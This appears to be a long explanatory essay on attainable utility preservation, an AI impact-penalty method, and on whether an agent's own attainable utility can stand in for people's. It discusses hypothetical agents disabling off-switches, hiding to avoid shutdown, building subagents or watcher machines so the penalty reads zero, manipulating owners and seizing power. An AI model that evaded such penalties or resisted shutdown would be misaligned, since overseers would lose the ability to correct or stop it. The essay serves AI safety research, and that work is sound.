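# Whether an AI agent's own attainable utility is a valid proxy for humans' attainable utility

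## What the penalty measures, and what people want preserved

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for keeping an artificial agent from doing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. Alex Turner proposed it in 2018 and developed it with several co-authors while he was a graduate student at Oregon State University. Under AUP, the agent loses reward whenever it changes how well it could achieve a range of goals, most of which nobody has asked it to pursue. The hope is that an agent that roughly preserves its own abilities will also roughly preserve people's abilities. The method is meant to protect people, but its formula has no term for them, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

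AI safety researchers call this kind of damage side effects. Designers tell a learning agent what to do with a reward function, a rule that scores situations with numbers, and such rules tend to leave things out. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gives the example of a factory robot. It is easy to reward the robot for assembling widgets, but impractical to write down everything it must avoid, such as spilling the paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring the workers.

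Designers can repair some of these omissions afterwards. When they see the robot go to the wrong place, they can rewrite the reward function, but this doesn't repair a machine that the robot has already broken. For that reason, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat specification as a game of many rounds, in which the designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it. They want the agent to keep a bad early round from spoiling the later ones.

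### Reward, value and attainable utility

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected total discounted reward that any policy could collect starting from state $s$. Turner calls this the attainable utility (AU) of the goal $R$ at $s$.

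For example, if a goal gives 1 point for reaching a door three moves away, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its AU is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. If somebody welds the door shut, the AU drops to 0.

Attainable utility (AU) measures what an agent could achieve, not what it has achieved. If the goal is money, a person's AU is how much more she could make in the next year if she acted as well as possible. An agent computes its AU from its beliefs about the consequences of its actions, so an agent with a bad model of the world will misjudge its own abilities.

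This literature uses a reward function to represent an agent's goal. Turner has since added a warning to his early posts that this is a misconception about how AI systems work, because reward during training shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming what the system pursues. The definition of AU still holds, since how well a party could do as scored by $R$ does not depend on what the party is pursuing. Predictions about what an AUP agent would do are less secure, because they assume that the agent maximises the reward it receives.

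### The penalty

In its standard one-step form, which Turner and colleagues give in the 2020 paper, the AUP reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The term $R(s,a)$ is the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. $R_1,\dots,R_n$ are auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions, often random, used only to compute the penalty. $Q^*_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the agent's AU for the auxiliary goal $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, which is the reward for the action itself under $R_i$ plus the discounted AU of the state it leads to. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Each term in the sum therefore measures how far the action moves the agent's AU for one auxiliary goal, up or down, from what it would be if the agent did nothing. The number $\lambda$, zero or larger, sets how much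 reward the agent loses for a given change.

Suppose a robot can cross a room quickly by shoving a crate into a corner from which it can never retrieve it. The robot's AU for the auxiliary goal "have the crate in the middle of the room" would be 0.8 after waiting and 0 after the shove. Its AU for a second auxiliary goal, "stand at the far wall", would be 0.8 after waiting and 0.9 after the shove, which brings the robot closer to the wall. The absolute changes, 0.8 and 0.1, average 0.45, so with $\lambda = 1$ the shove reduces the robot's reward by 0.45 points. A path around the crate would change these AUs much less.

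The earlier version in *Conservative Agency* differs only in dividing the summed change by the agent's total AU for the auxiliary goals under inaction. Turner and colleagues did this so that the penalty would not depend on the absolute size of a reward function, which is arbitrary. In the crate example, this gives 0.9 divided by 1.6, or about 0.56. With this scaling, an action that destroys every auxiliary ability receives a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. They loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward may have gone wrong.

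The formula above uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting now with doing nothing now, from the state the agent has actually reached. A designer could instead compare with the starting state, but then the agent is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the hands of a clock moving. The original inaction baseline compares with the world as it would now be had the agent never acted, which can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. A robot that has earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then throws the vase away, because the vase would be gone if the robot had never acted.

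People enter the penalty calculation only indirectly. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked Turner about a case from Victoria Krakovna's work in which an agent opens a door, and wind will blow through the house and break a vase unless the agent closes it. Closing the door would make the agent better able to achieve vase-related goals than doing nothing would, so the agent would be penalized for closing it. Turner answered that he had chosen the baseline largely with people in mind. Each action changes what will happen by default, including how people react. If they dislike what the agent did and move to stop it, their response affects what the agent can do next and so, one hopes, the penalty. But he conceded that the baseline does not distinguish a person's reaction from a gust of wind, and that he did not yet know a cleaner way to separate the two.

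The absolute value bars are also a choice. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because designers must stay able to correct the agent, though penalising gains looks perverse if the worry is lost ability. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. If it hides somewhere in the factory, it keeps abilities that shutdown would have taken away, so its AUs rise relative to inaction. A penalty only on decreases would not apply here, but the two-sided penalty does.

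The penalty catches an agent disabling its off-switch if the comparison looks far enough ahead. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has two time steps in which to disable the switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch at the first step differs little from waiting, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the second. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the paper's default discount factor of 0.996. The paper's remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after each option and compare the abilities that remain at the end.

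### Power

Many discussions of AUP speak of power where the formula speaks of particular goals. In the ordinary sense power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals: money confers it, and physical restraint takes it away. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this into a formal measure, written POWER, by averaging AU over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

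$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because an agent can't control the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that cannot leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can either stay or move permanently to one neighbouring state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the neighbour but must return immediately each time, its POWER is about 0.58 for $\gamma$ close to 1.

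POWER depends on the distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER, as Turner and colleagues point out. A claim that somebody has lost power is therefore always relative to some distribution of goals, even when nobody specifies it.

AUP with many random auxiliary goals is close to a penalty on changes in POWER, but it is stricter. AUP averages the absolute change in the agent's ability to achieve each goal, so gains add to the penalty just as losses do. POWER averages the abilities themselves, so gains offset losses when it changes. In the crate example, the robot's average AU falls by 0.35 but the penalty is 0.45, because the small gain partly offsets the loss in the average and adds to the penalty. An action that made an agent better at half its goals and equally worse at the rest would not change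 its average ability but would still be penalized. Turner nevertheless describes the idea behind AUP as a penalty on changes in power, and his catastrophic convergence conjecture supports that version. The conjecture holds that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. A later variant, agent-reward AUP, replaces the random goals in the penalty with the agent's own task reward.

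### What people want preserved

The discussion so far has concerned only the agent, but Turner originally cared about attainable utility because of what matters to people. Researchers had mostly thought of an AI system's impact as the amount of change in the world, such as broken objects or states that nobody can reach any more. Turner proposed that an event has impact on a person when it changes that person's ability to get what they want. If something jumbled a group of stars forever beyond our reach, the physical change would be enormous, but hardly anyone would be less able to get what they want.

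Readers tested the limits of Turner's account in the discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post where he set it out. One brought up a taxi driver whose passenger announces a destination, which changes everything the driver does for the next half hour. Turner answered that if the driver has no preference among destinations, the news has no impact on him under this account, because he has learned something without becoming any better or worse able to get what he wants. Another reader imagined the destruction of a distant planet full of joy and suffering in amounts that exactly cancel out, and objected that this would surely feel like a big deal. Turner replied that to him it would feel like learning a fact.

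That exchange leaves the psychological question unsettled. The question matters less for AI safety, because the account only has to identify losses that people have reason to fear, and becoming unable to get what one wants is plainly such a loss. Turner readily granted that the claim is a tautology. He thought it worth stating because almost all earlier work on impact had failed to acknowledge that we want an AI to leave us able to get what we want. When asked which sense of "want" he meant, he said he had not considered the question at length, though anyone who tries to write down a person's AU will face it early.

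In Turner's account, an event's impact depends on whom it affects. He gives the example of the sea flooding a forest, which leaves deer far less able to survive there and fish more able to. A party's capabilities, goals, position and knowledge all affect what an event does to them.

In 2018, Turner defined impact as change in our ability to achieve our goals. He considered formalising it with the utilities that humanity can attain, but judged that too complicated and wrote that "we get more desirable behavior by using the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy". He stated the assumption behind this proxy as "the agent's ability to achieve goals ≈ our ability to achieve goals".

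### Two substitutions

That line substitutes the agent's ability for people's ability. The auxiliary goals are a second substitution, since they stand in for whatever people want. A designer could accept either substitution without the other.

The agent's AU for a goal $R$, written $V^A_R(s)$, is the best it could do at $R$ from state $s$ if it turned all its effort to $R$, with people's behaviour counted as part of its environment. A human's AU for their own goal $G$, written $V^H_G(s \mid \pi_A)$, is conditioned on the agent's policy $\pi_A$ because the agent is part of the human's environment, and what the human can achieve depends on what the agent actually does. If an agent pockets the only key to a room, it can still open the door about as well as before, but everyone else's AU for getting in depends on whether its policy ever has it hand the key over.

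| | Auxiliary goals $R_i$ | The human's own goal $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's ability** | $V^A_{R_i}(s)$: what AUP with auxiliary goals penalises changes in | $V^A_G(s)$: how well the agent could serve the human's goal if someone directed it to |
| **The human's ability** | $V^H_{R_i}(s \mid \pi_A)$: how well the human could achieve arbitrary goals, close to the human's power | $V^H_G(s \mid \pi_A)$: what people want preserved |

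AUP measures the quantity in the top left of the table, but safety depends on the one in the bottom right. The published papers mostly argue for the move along the top row. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues say that the agent should preserve "its ability to optimize the correct objective". They propose that preserving its ability to optimize arbitrary objectives will often achieve this, because these abilities tend to change together. For example, spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a destroyed robot can't pursue any goal. Turner also proved a modest theorem in 2018, that an action which changes an agent's AU for its own goal also changes its AU for at least one other goal. In small simulated worlds, preserving AU for a handful of random goals has been enough to protect an objective that none of them described.

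All of this concerns a single agent, and Turner and colleagues state in their 2020 paper that they neither assume nor model the presence of another. Their good results are evidence that random goals can stand in for the right goal, but they don't show whether the agent's attainable utility can stand in for a person's.

Filan put that second question to Turner on AXRP. If a robot breaks his vase, Filan said, the problem seems to be that he loses the ability to do what he wants, not that the robot loses the ability to do what it might want. He asked whether the robot's ability is measured just because its available actions are already known. Turner agreed that this was a big part of it. A human's action space is hard to quantify, and he said he did not know how to deal with the problems that come up. He also gave an argument for the move down the table. If people stay able to correct the robot,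 and the robot stays able to do the right thing, then there is a limit to how far people's value for their true goal can fall. The argument works only if the robot's ability is in some sense a measure of the person's, which, he added, "isn't always true". For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner can.

So convenience explains much of the choice, and the floor holds only if people keep control of the agent. An agent that takes that control away could keep every ability it needs to serve $G$ without ever using those abilities for anyone.

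### What a valid proxy would have to do

People who ask whether the agent's AU is a valid proxy may mean quite different things. The most demanding reading is that the agent's AU equals the human's, or at least changes by the same amount. The coffee example already shows that this is false. The demand also probably doesn't mean much, because multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies the AU by ten without changing which behaviour is optimal, so two parties' AUs can match only after someone picks a common scale.

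On a looser reading, the agent's AU is a valid proxy if whatever raises or lowers it does the same to people's AU. The flood example shows that this can fail between deer and fish. It can fail just as easily between an agent and its owners, for instance when the agent takes their money and its own AU goes up while theirs goes down. This failure isn't a problem for AUP, because the two-sided penalty applies whether the agent's AU rises or falls.

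That leaves a one-way requirement. Write $\Delta V^H_G$ for the difference that a plan makes to a human's AU compared with inaction. Whenever $\Delta V^H_G$ is a large negative number, the AUP penalty for the plan must also be large. The converse need not hold, so AUP may also penalize plans that hurt nobody. One of Turner's readers asked about an agent that has to invent a better solar cell and begins by reading a materials science textbook, which plausibly increases its ability to do many things. If AUP penalizes the agent for this, it makes the agent less useful without making anyone less safe.

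This is the weakest of these readings, and it is the one safety needs. It does require the change in the agent's AU to be large enough, which agreement in direction doesn't guarantee. A human catastrophe that came with a tiny fall in the agent's AU would satisfy the same-direction reading, but the penalty would be too small to outweigh the task reward. How large the penalty has to be depends on how heavily other plans are penalized. Turner suggests that a measure should give catastrophic plans at least, say, ten times the penalty of the most disruptive plan the designers would be happy to see. The designers could then start with a very large $\lambda$, at which the agent does next to nothing, and lower it gradually until the agent does something useful, stopping well before the reward for a catastrophic plan would outweigh its penalty.

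The one-way requirement is weak for any single plan, but it must hold for every plan. An AUP agent looks for plans with high task reward and a low penalty. If even one available plan greatly reduces people's attainable utility while leaving the agent's measured abilities about where inaction would have left them, a capable enough agent may find it. A good correlation between the two across ordinary actions would not prevent this.

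## The case for the proxy: an agent that gains no power leaves people theirs

Turner has given two arguments that an agent which holds its own attainable utility (AU) steady will also preserve people's. In 2018 he argued that most goals draw on the same resources, so a large change in the ability to pursue one also affects the ability to pursue many others. By 2020 he was arguing that an agent would have little reason to ruin people except to gain power for itself, so penalizing its gains removes that reason. The later argument is stronger, partly because it relies much less on the agent's AU as a measure of people's.

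### Most goals draw on the same resources

The 2018 argument begins with an analogy to overfitting in statistics. A model that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data, and Turner thought that a reward-maximising agent similarly reshapes the world to suit one reward function until it suits little else. An agent that makes one paperclip leaves nearly all its energy and materials available for other projects, but if it turns the planet into paperclips, almost nothing is left for any other goal.

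Actions can also expand what an agent can do. Tuning a paperclip machine helps an agent make paperclips, but inventing a widely useful algorithm helps it pursue almost any goal. Turner wanted the penalty to apply whenever an agent spends or acquires large amounts of general resources.

He suspected that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters, because power helps achieve any of them. Money is an everyday example. If a thief empties someone's bank account, the victim becomes less able to take a holiday, buy a house or retire, and a friend tracking only one of these plans would still notice the loss. On this view, even a trivial auxiliary goal might be enough, such as one that gives 1 point whenever the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise.

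Later experiments fit this picture. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. They found that preserving AU for a single randomly generated reward function let the agent avoid many side effects. Turner thought it was significant that one function was enough, because if AUP worked by keeping particular states of the world within reach, it should need a great many auxiliary goals to cover a world with millions of states. This is decent evidence that the agent's own goals depend on something in common, but for the proxy to work, people's goals must depend on it too.

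In a worked example from 2018, an agent stands in a row of three squares and has three auxiliary goals, one for being in each square. It believes there is a 95% chance that a human is about to shut it off, after which it can achieve nothing. If the human is, disabling the off-switch would raise the agent's AU for every goal from 0 to 1, so the average change is 0.95. This early version of AUP divided the penalty by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and Turner set that impact at 0.5 for the example. The scaled penalty of 1.9 exceeds the most the agent can gain from the task, which is 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone and the human can still use it.

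That calculation doesn't refer to what the human wants. It works because disabling the switch reduces the human's control over the agent and increases the agent's AU. Turner's 2020 argument relies much more heavily on this opposition.

### The "no free attainable utility" theorem

The theorem mentioned earlier, that an agent can't change its AU for its own goal without changing its AU for some other goal, comes from the 2018 proposal. It describes goals as utility functions that score histories of the agent's actions and observations between 0 and 1, and it considers the set $\mathcal{U}$ of all computable functions of this kind. Write $Q_u(ha)$ for how well the agent expects it could do at $u$ after history $h$ and action $a$, and $u_A$ for the agent's own goal. The theorem states that

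$$Q_{u_A}(ha) \neq Q_{u_A}(h\varnothing) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, u \in \mathcal{U},\ u \neq u_A:\; Q_u(ha) \neq Q_u(h\varnothing)$$

To prove this, suppose that the action makes the agent better able to achieve $u_A$. The agent always controls its own actions, so the gain must come from a higher probability of some observation that $u_A$ scores highly, not from better actions to choose from. Some other computable function also scores that observation highly, so the agent's AU for that function rises too. The same reasoning covers a decrease.

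The theorem doesn't establish how large the change in this second AU is. The 2018 penalty weighted each utility function $u$ by $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $u$. If the only other function affected needed a 100-bit program, its weight would be $2^{-100}$, so it would add almost nothing to the penalty.

Turner recognised that the theorem was not enough to show that big impacts receive big penalties, so he added an informal argument. If anyone would consider an action a big deal, the reason must be fairly simple and can't depend on an intricate set of values. It should therefore matter to many goals, and the agent's AU should shift for all of them. This argument rests mostly on the common-currency idea.

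AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said the theorem depends on including all computable utility functions. He imagined a world in which broken vases and flowerpots stay broken. The auxiliary goals differ only in how much they value intact vases compared with intact flowerpots, and all assign 0 utility when nothing is intact. There are infinitely many such goals, but if everything is already broken when the agent starts, its attainable utility for each is 0 whatever it does, so it never incurs a penalty.

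Turner agreed, though he expected that many finite sets of goals would work in the real world because the goals all depend on power. Shah took the theorem to show that the penalty biases the agent towards doing nothing, while Turner thought it showed more generally that no clever complete plan can advance the agent's goal without changing anything else. Shah's reading is safer for anyone worried about the effects on people, because the theorem doesn't specify which other goal is affected and concerns only the agent's abilities.

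### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

An example Turner gave in 2020 shows why shared resources aren't enough. Somebody builds a settlement, and a rival seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards to keep the builder out. The land is as good as ever, and the rival can farm it, trade from it or even hand it back. The rival could therefore give the builder everything the builder wants, but doesn't intend to, and the builder can now do very little. Because both parties' goals depend on the same land, seizing it raised the rival's AU and lowered the builder's.

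Here the agent's attainable utility and people's do not move in the same direction, and Turner's later argument starts from that fact. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, which he posted as TurnTrout (2020), proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". Turner defines a catastrophe for someone as an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. A goal is aligned if all its optimal policies do what people want when the agent cares enough about the future.

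He derived the catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC) from two claims:

1. As long as people still control the future, their long-term AU remains reasonably high.
2. Realistically, the only incentive agents have to take that control away is to gain power for their own goals.

Turner thought that people's ability to get what they want is much sturdier than a written description of their values, so the first claim can hold even if human values are fragile. He accepted that a machine that captured every human value except the dislike of monotony might fill the future with one endlessly repeated experience. But people who have energy, materials, time and competence can repair a great deal. In his example, a traumatic event that harmed only humans, and left fish and machines as they were, would also make people worse at surviving or at building red cubes. It would therefore reduce their power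 in general, not just their ability to satisfy a delicate preference.

Competition supports the second claim. Suppose two agents have the same reward function, which rewards each for drinking coffee. They still compete, because each wants the coffee for itself. Two agents rewarded for power would compete in the same way, and most other goals require enough land, energy or money that agents pursuing them would also come into some conflict.

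Turner listed several exceptions to the conjecture. An agent that only wants to do nothing has an unaligned goal but harms nobody. One that values human suffering for its own sake would be catastrophic without any further motive. An AI that mismanages a power grid might set off a nuclear war by accident. Turner also considered only a single capable AI, not the harm that many such systems might do collectively. At the end of his 2020 series, he gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. Its supporting evidence is contested. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the mathematical results on power-seeking, including Turner's.

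### From the conjecture to a penalty

If catastrophic optimal policies come from an incentive to seek power, then an agent without that incentive should have no catastrophic optimal policy. This contrapositive of the CCC supports AUP, because designers would only have to keep the agent from benefiting from gains in power, without making its goal resemble a human goal.

Joe Collman, a reader of the post, noticed that the published wording doesn't quite support this step. People teleported to the Moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but having oxygen wouldn't necessarily keep them alive. Collman suggested a stronger version, which he thought Turner meant: if the optimal policy for a goal that isn't evil in itself is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.

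The word "tend" causes a further difficulty. Even if nearly all catastrophic policies seek power, a large share of the policies that don't seek power could still be catastrophic. Suppose that, of 1,000 unaligned goals, 980 have optimal policies that cause catastrophe by seeking power. The other 20 have optimal policies that don't seek power, but 10 of these are catastrophic anyway. To reach his conclusion, Turner needs the conjecture to hold with few exceptions among the policies that a penalty leaves attractive.

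If we grant the stronger version, the agent's AU matters for a different reason than it did in 2018. A bank might discourage embezzlement by making sure no clerk can get richer from customers' accounts, because a clerk who can't profit from stealing has lost the usual motive. This can work even though the clerk's wealth is a poor estimate of customers' losses, since customers can lose everything in a fire while the clerk gains nothing. Similarly, Turner's penalty measures the gain that would make harming people worthwhile to the agent, rather than the total harm.

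The agent's AU and people's AU therefore don't have to be equal, or even move together. In the typical disaster Turner has in mind, the agent's AU rises while people's AU collapses. His argument requires that whenever an agent has a reason to take people's power, doing so would raise its own AU enough to trigger a large penalty.

Turner called the idea $\text{AUP}_\text{conceptual}$ to distinguish it from any particular formula. The agent receives reward for its task and loses reward according to how much it changes its power, in the ordinary sense of the word. If its task is making paperclips, it should look for narrow improvements to paperclip production rather than build many factories or copy itself.

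The idea is attractive because designers wouldn't need a model of human values. They would restrict the agent's gains in power whatever people wanted. They also wouldn't need to teach the agent which objects in its world are people. In the discussion under the post, Steven Byrnes asked whether the agent would instead have to locate the abstract concept of AU in its model of the world. TurnTrout replied that AU comes directly from reward, which is given in reinforcement learning. They were discussing a related proposal for learning values, but the answer also applies to AUP.

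Distant effects also become less of a problem. An agent might set off a tornado by walking north and a volcanic eruption by walking south, through chains of events that nobody could trace. A method that penalises changes to the world needs a way to determine which of these the agent is responsible for, whereas an agent under $\text{AUP}_\text{conceptual}$ only has to consider how its own power has changed.

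The restriction also applies to good uses of power. People might want an AI to secure the future against other dangerous AIs, and Turner conceded that AUP would probably forbid this because it takes a lot of power. He hoped AUP agents would do more modest work. The task reward still reflects some of what people want, and people can switch off an agent they dislike as long as it hasn't gained power over them.

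### Penalising the agent for its own success

To turn this idea into a formula, Turner began with staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal. An agent that gathers resources, avoids being turned off or takes over the world becomes better able to survive, so its attainable utility for survival is a reasonable stand-in for its power.

A very clever agent could evade the penalty. Suppose it builds a machine that watches its behaviour and, whenever the agent uses its resources to survive, limits it to the survival prospects it had at the start. The agent's survival AU then doesn't change, so the agent can gain as much power as it likes for its real task without penalty. A similar trick might work against any fixed auxiliary goal that differs from the agent's real goal.

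Turner's solution was to use the task reward $R$ as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power to become better at $R$, and it can't become better at $R$ while its AU for $R$ stays the same. The penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}\left|Q^*_R(s,a)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

One objection is that the agent maximises $R_{\text{AUP}}$, the task reward minus the penalty, rather than $R$, so its AU for $R_{\text{AUP}}$ could perhaps rise sharply while its AU for $R$ stayed level. Turner answered that the penalty only ever subtracts, so $V^*_R(s) \geq V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)$ in every state, which makes the AU for $R$ an upper bound. He admitted in a footnote that the AU for $R_{\text{AUP}}$ may still have room to grow within that bound, though he didn't think this was a big deal. For example, an agent with an AU of 10 for $R$ and 2 for $R_{\text{AUP}}$ could increase the second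 fivefold without changing the first.

The new penalty has a flaw of its own. $Q^*_R(s,a)$ includes the reward the agent receives at once for taking action $a$, so the agent pays for every bit of progress it makes on its task. Turner therefore dropped the immediate reward. Write $N_R(s,a)$ for the agent's expected AU for $R$ in the state that follows action $a$. The part of the penalty that measures change becomes

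$$\left|N_R(s,a)-N_R(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent can now collect any amount of reward this turn, as long as it doesn't end up better placed for the next one. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that allowing this is safe only if collecting immediate reward is safe.

The next difficulty was that an agent already able to achieve nearly everything has little left to gain, and Turner suspected that the last small gains are the dangerous ones. An agent might move from an AU of 0.5 to 0.9 by being useful to its designers and protecting itself sensibly, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power from people. Dividing by $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$ makes these last gains count for even less, because the divisor grows as the agent becomes more powerful.

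Turner instead divided by $V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$, the amount the agent loses by waiting one turn. Suppose a powerful agent has no immediate reward available and a discount factor close to 1, and its AU is 0.99 if it acts optimally and 0.98 if it waits. The old scaling gives the optimal action a penalty of about $0.01\lambda$, while the new scaling divides 0.01 by 0.01 and gives the full $\lambda$. If waiting is already optimal, the denominator is zero and the agent waits.

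Finally, Turner stopped penalising decreases. An agent can lower its AU for $R$ by using up a one-off reward, or by following a cautious plan when a more effective one is available, and designers want to allow both. The finished version of agent-reward AUP is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(N_R(s,a)-N_R(s,\varnothing),\;0\right)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The last change removes a protection that the two-sided penalty provided. If a plan ruins the agent's prospects along with everyone else's, the numerator is zero, so the agent loses only whatever task reward the plan forfeits. An agent has no general reason to choose such a plan, but it might cause this kind of ruin by mistake or accept it for a large immediate reward. Agent-reward AUP relies on the CCC or some other safeguard to cover these cases.

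Turner made one check in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, using an off-switch level like the one described earlier. The agent had two turns to disable the switch and earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. With the earlier one-step penalty, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less. Its only substantial penalty came from finishing, which ended the level and wiped out its auxiliary AUs. With the new version, the agent disabled the switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, and its penalty came from following the best plan for $R$ on the way to the goal.

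Designers who started with a high $\lambda$ and lowered it slowly would therefore have a wider margin before the agent began to resist. The result is encouraging, but the level has only about 19 states, and Turner left open whether the formula would favour mild plans in a rich environment.

He did work out how much of a gap between safe and dangerous plans would be enough. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable one, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. His simplified criterion is

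$$\frac{\text{smallest catastrophic impact}}{\text{largest reasonable impact}}\geq\frac{1+\alpha}{0.3}$$

With a ratio of 10, $1+\alpha$ can be as large as 3. A satisfactory plan is then sure to have appeared by the time $\lambda$ falls to a certain value, and the designers could reduce $\lambda$ to a third of that value before a catastrophic plan could become optimal. They wouldn't need to know what people value, or how badly the reward function overrates a particular disaster. But they would need good reason to believe the ratio is that large, and Turner expected their case for it to remain informal.

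### Turner's reservations

Turner was much more confident in the idea than in the formula. In 2020 he put 85% on $\text{AUP}_\text{conceptual}$ preventing catastrophe if the CCC is true. He put 70% on the CCC, which implies about a 60% chance that the CCC is true and $\text{AUP}_\text{conceptual}$ prevents catastrophe. He put 25% on there being a simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance, and 65% on the claim that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own AU is better than penalising gains in other AUs. Shah and Victoria Krakovna doubted the move to the agent's own reward.

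Turner listed the formula's remaining problems in an appendix. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that an agent might build a subagent that restrains it so that its attainable utility (AU) is always the same whether it acts or waits, which would keep the penalty at zero. Turner was also concerned that the agent might take extra steps to smooth small fluctuations in its AU, or commit itself to permanent inaction as early as possible, to avoid further penalties.

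Later work has used AUP without relying on it alone to protect people's control. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extension of AUP as one of five objectives. Deferring to people and preserving their access to the off-switch are separate objectives, so neither depends on whether the agent's AU tracks the human's.

Turner later warned that a system doesn't necessarily come to pursue the reward it is trained on, a more fundamental problem than those in his appendix. He writes that in many cases a reward signal works more like a learning rate for each piece of training data, affecting how strongly an experience changes the system.

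Agent-reward AUP is especially exposed to this. It was meant to close the survival loophole by making the agent's goal and the penalised goal identical. If training on $R$ produces a system that pursues another goal $G'$, the two goals differ again, and the system may seek power for $G'$ even when its AU for $R$ hardly changes. Random auxiliary goals are somewhat less exposed, because Turner intended them to register power that is useful for almost anything. But in a trained system the penalty is part of the reward, so it too can only shape what the system becomes. The argument applies most directly to an agent that explicitly searches for plans with high $R_{\text{AUP}}$, which is how Turner described his agent in 2018. He has since said that his theorems on power-seeking are informative about the utility functions a system might use in its own planning, not about optimal policies for a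 reward function.

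## The case where people act only through the agent

The argument from power treats the agent as a possible rival that might take what people need. Turner has also defended the proxy in a setting without this rivalry, because people can act there only by directing the agent. Engineers on Earth are nearly in this position with a rover on Mars. They can't pick up a rock themselves, so they can do only what the rover can do when they ask, and if it breaks its drill, they can no longer drill.

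Suppose that the agent switches to the best available policy for a goal $G$ as soon as a person asks for it, and that she can affect the environment in no other way. Asking is then the best thing she can do for $G$, and

$$V^H_G(s\mid\pi_A)=V^A_G(s)$$

When a person acts only through the agent, her attainable utility (AU) is the agent's AU for her goal. The agent's ability therefore no longer has to be a proxy for anyone else's, though the auxiliary goals still have to be a proxy for $G$.

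Turner discussed this case in a 2020 exchange with Victoria Krakovna. She expected agent-reward AUP to do badly in SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life. He agreed, and said the catastrophic convergence conjecture doesn't apply to SafeLife because the agent has nobody there to take power from. He suggested viewing the agent as people's only interface with a SafeLife level, so that it preserves their AU by preserving its own. He thought the boundary of such cases was a great question, but he didn't say where it lies.

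The boundary probably depends on the goal as well as the environment. A household robot's owner may rely on it completely to move a piano but can still make her own tea. The boundary also depends on whether the agent obeys. On AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested that AUP is more useful the more corrigible an agent is, meaning the more readily it lets people correct it. Turner agreed that AUP implicitly relies on some corrigibility, since otherwise the agent might keep pursuing a modest version of the wrong goal indefinitely. He also said that AUP does little to prevent an agent from manipulating people, except when manipulation would bring it power. If an agent talks its owner out of asking for $G$, it can still achieve $G$ as well as before, but she no longer asks it to.

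### A goal that arrives later

The 2019 case for AUP assumes something close to this setting, with designers correcting a flawed reward function as they go. By the time they supply the correct goal, $G$, they have lost whatever the agent failed to achieve for $G$ in the meantime, plus any lasting fall in $V^A_G$. AUP is meant to limit the lasting fall, but Turner and colleagues didn't assume that $G$ was among the auxiliary goals, so the designers can only hope that AUP protects $V^A_G$.

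Turner and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that an agent's ability to return to its starting state guarantees a limit on how far its AU for the true goal $G$ can fall. Suppose rewards are never negative and the agent can always get back within $k$ steps. Whatever $G$ is, the agent can go back and do what it could have done at the start, so it keeps at least $\gamma^k$ of its original AU. With $k=5$ and a discount factor of 0.996, that is 98%. But many environments contain irreversible changes, so the agent often can't preserve its ability to return.

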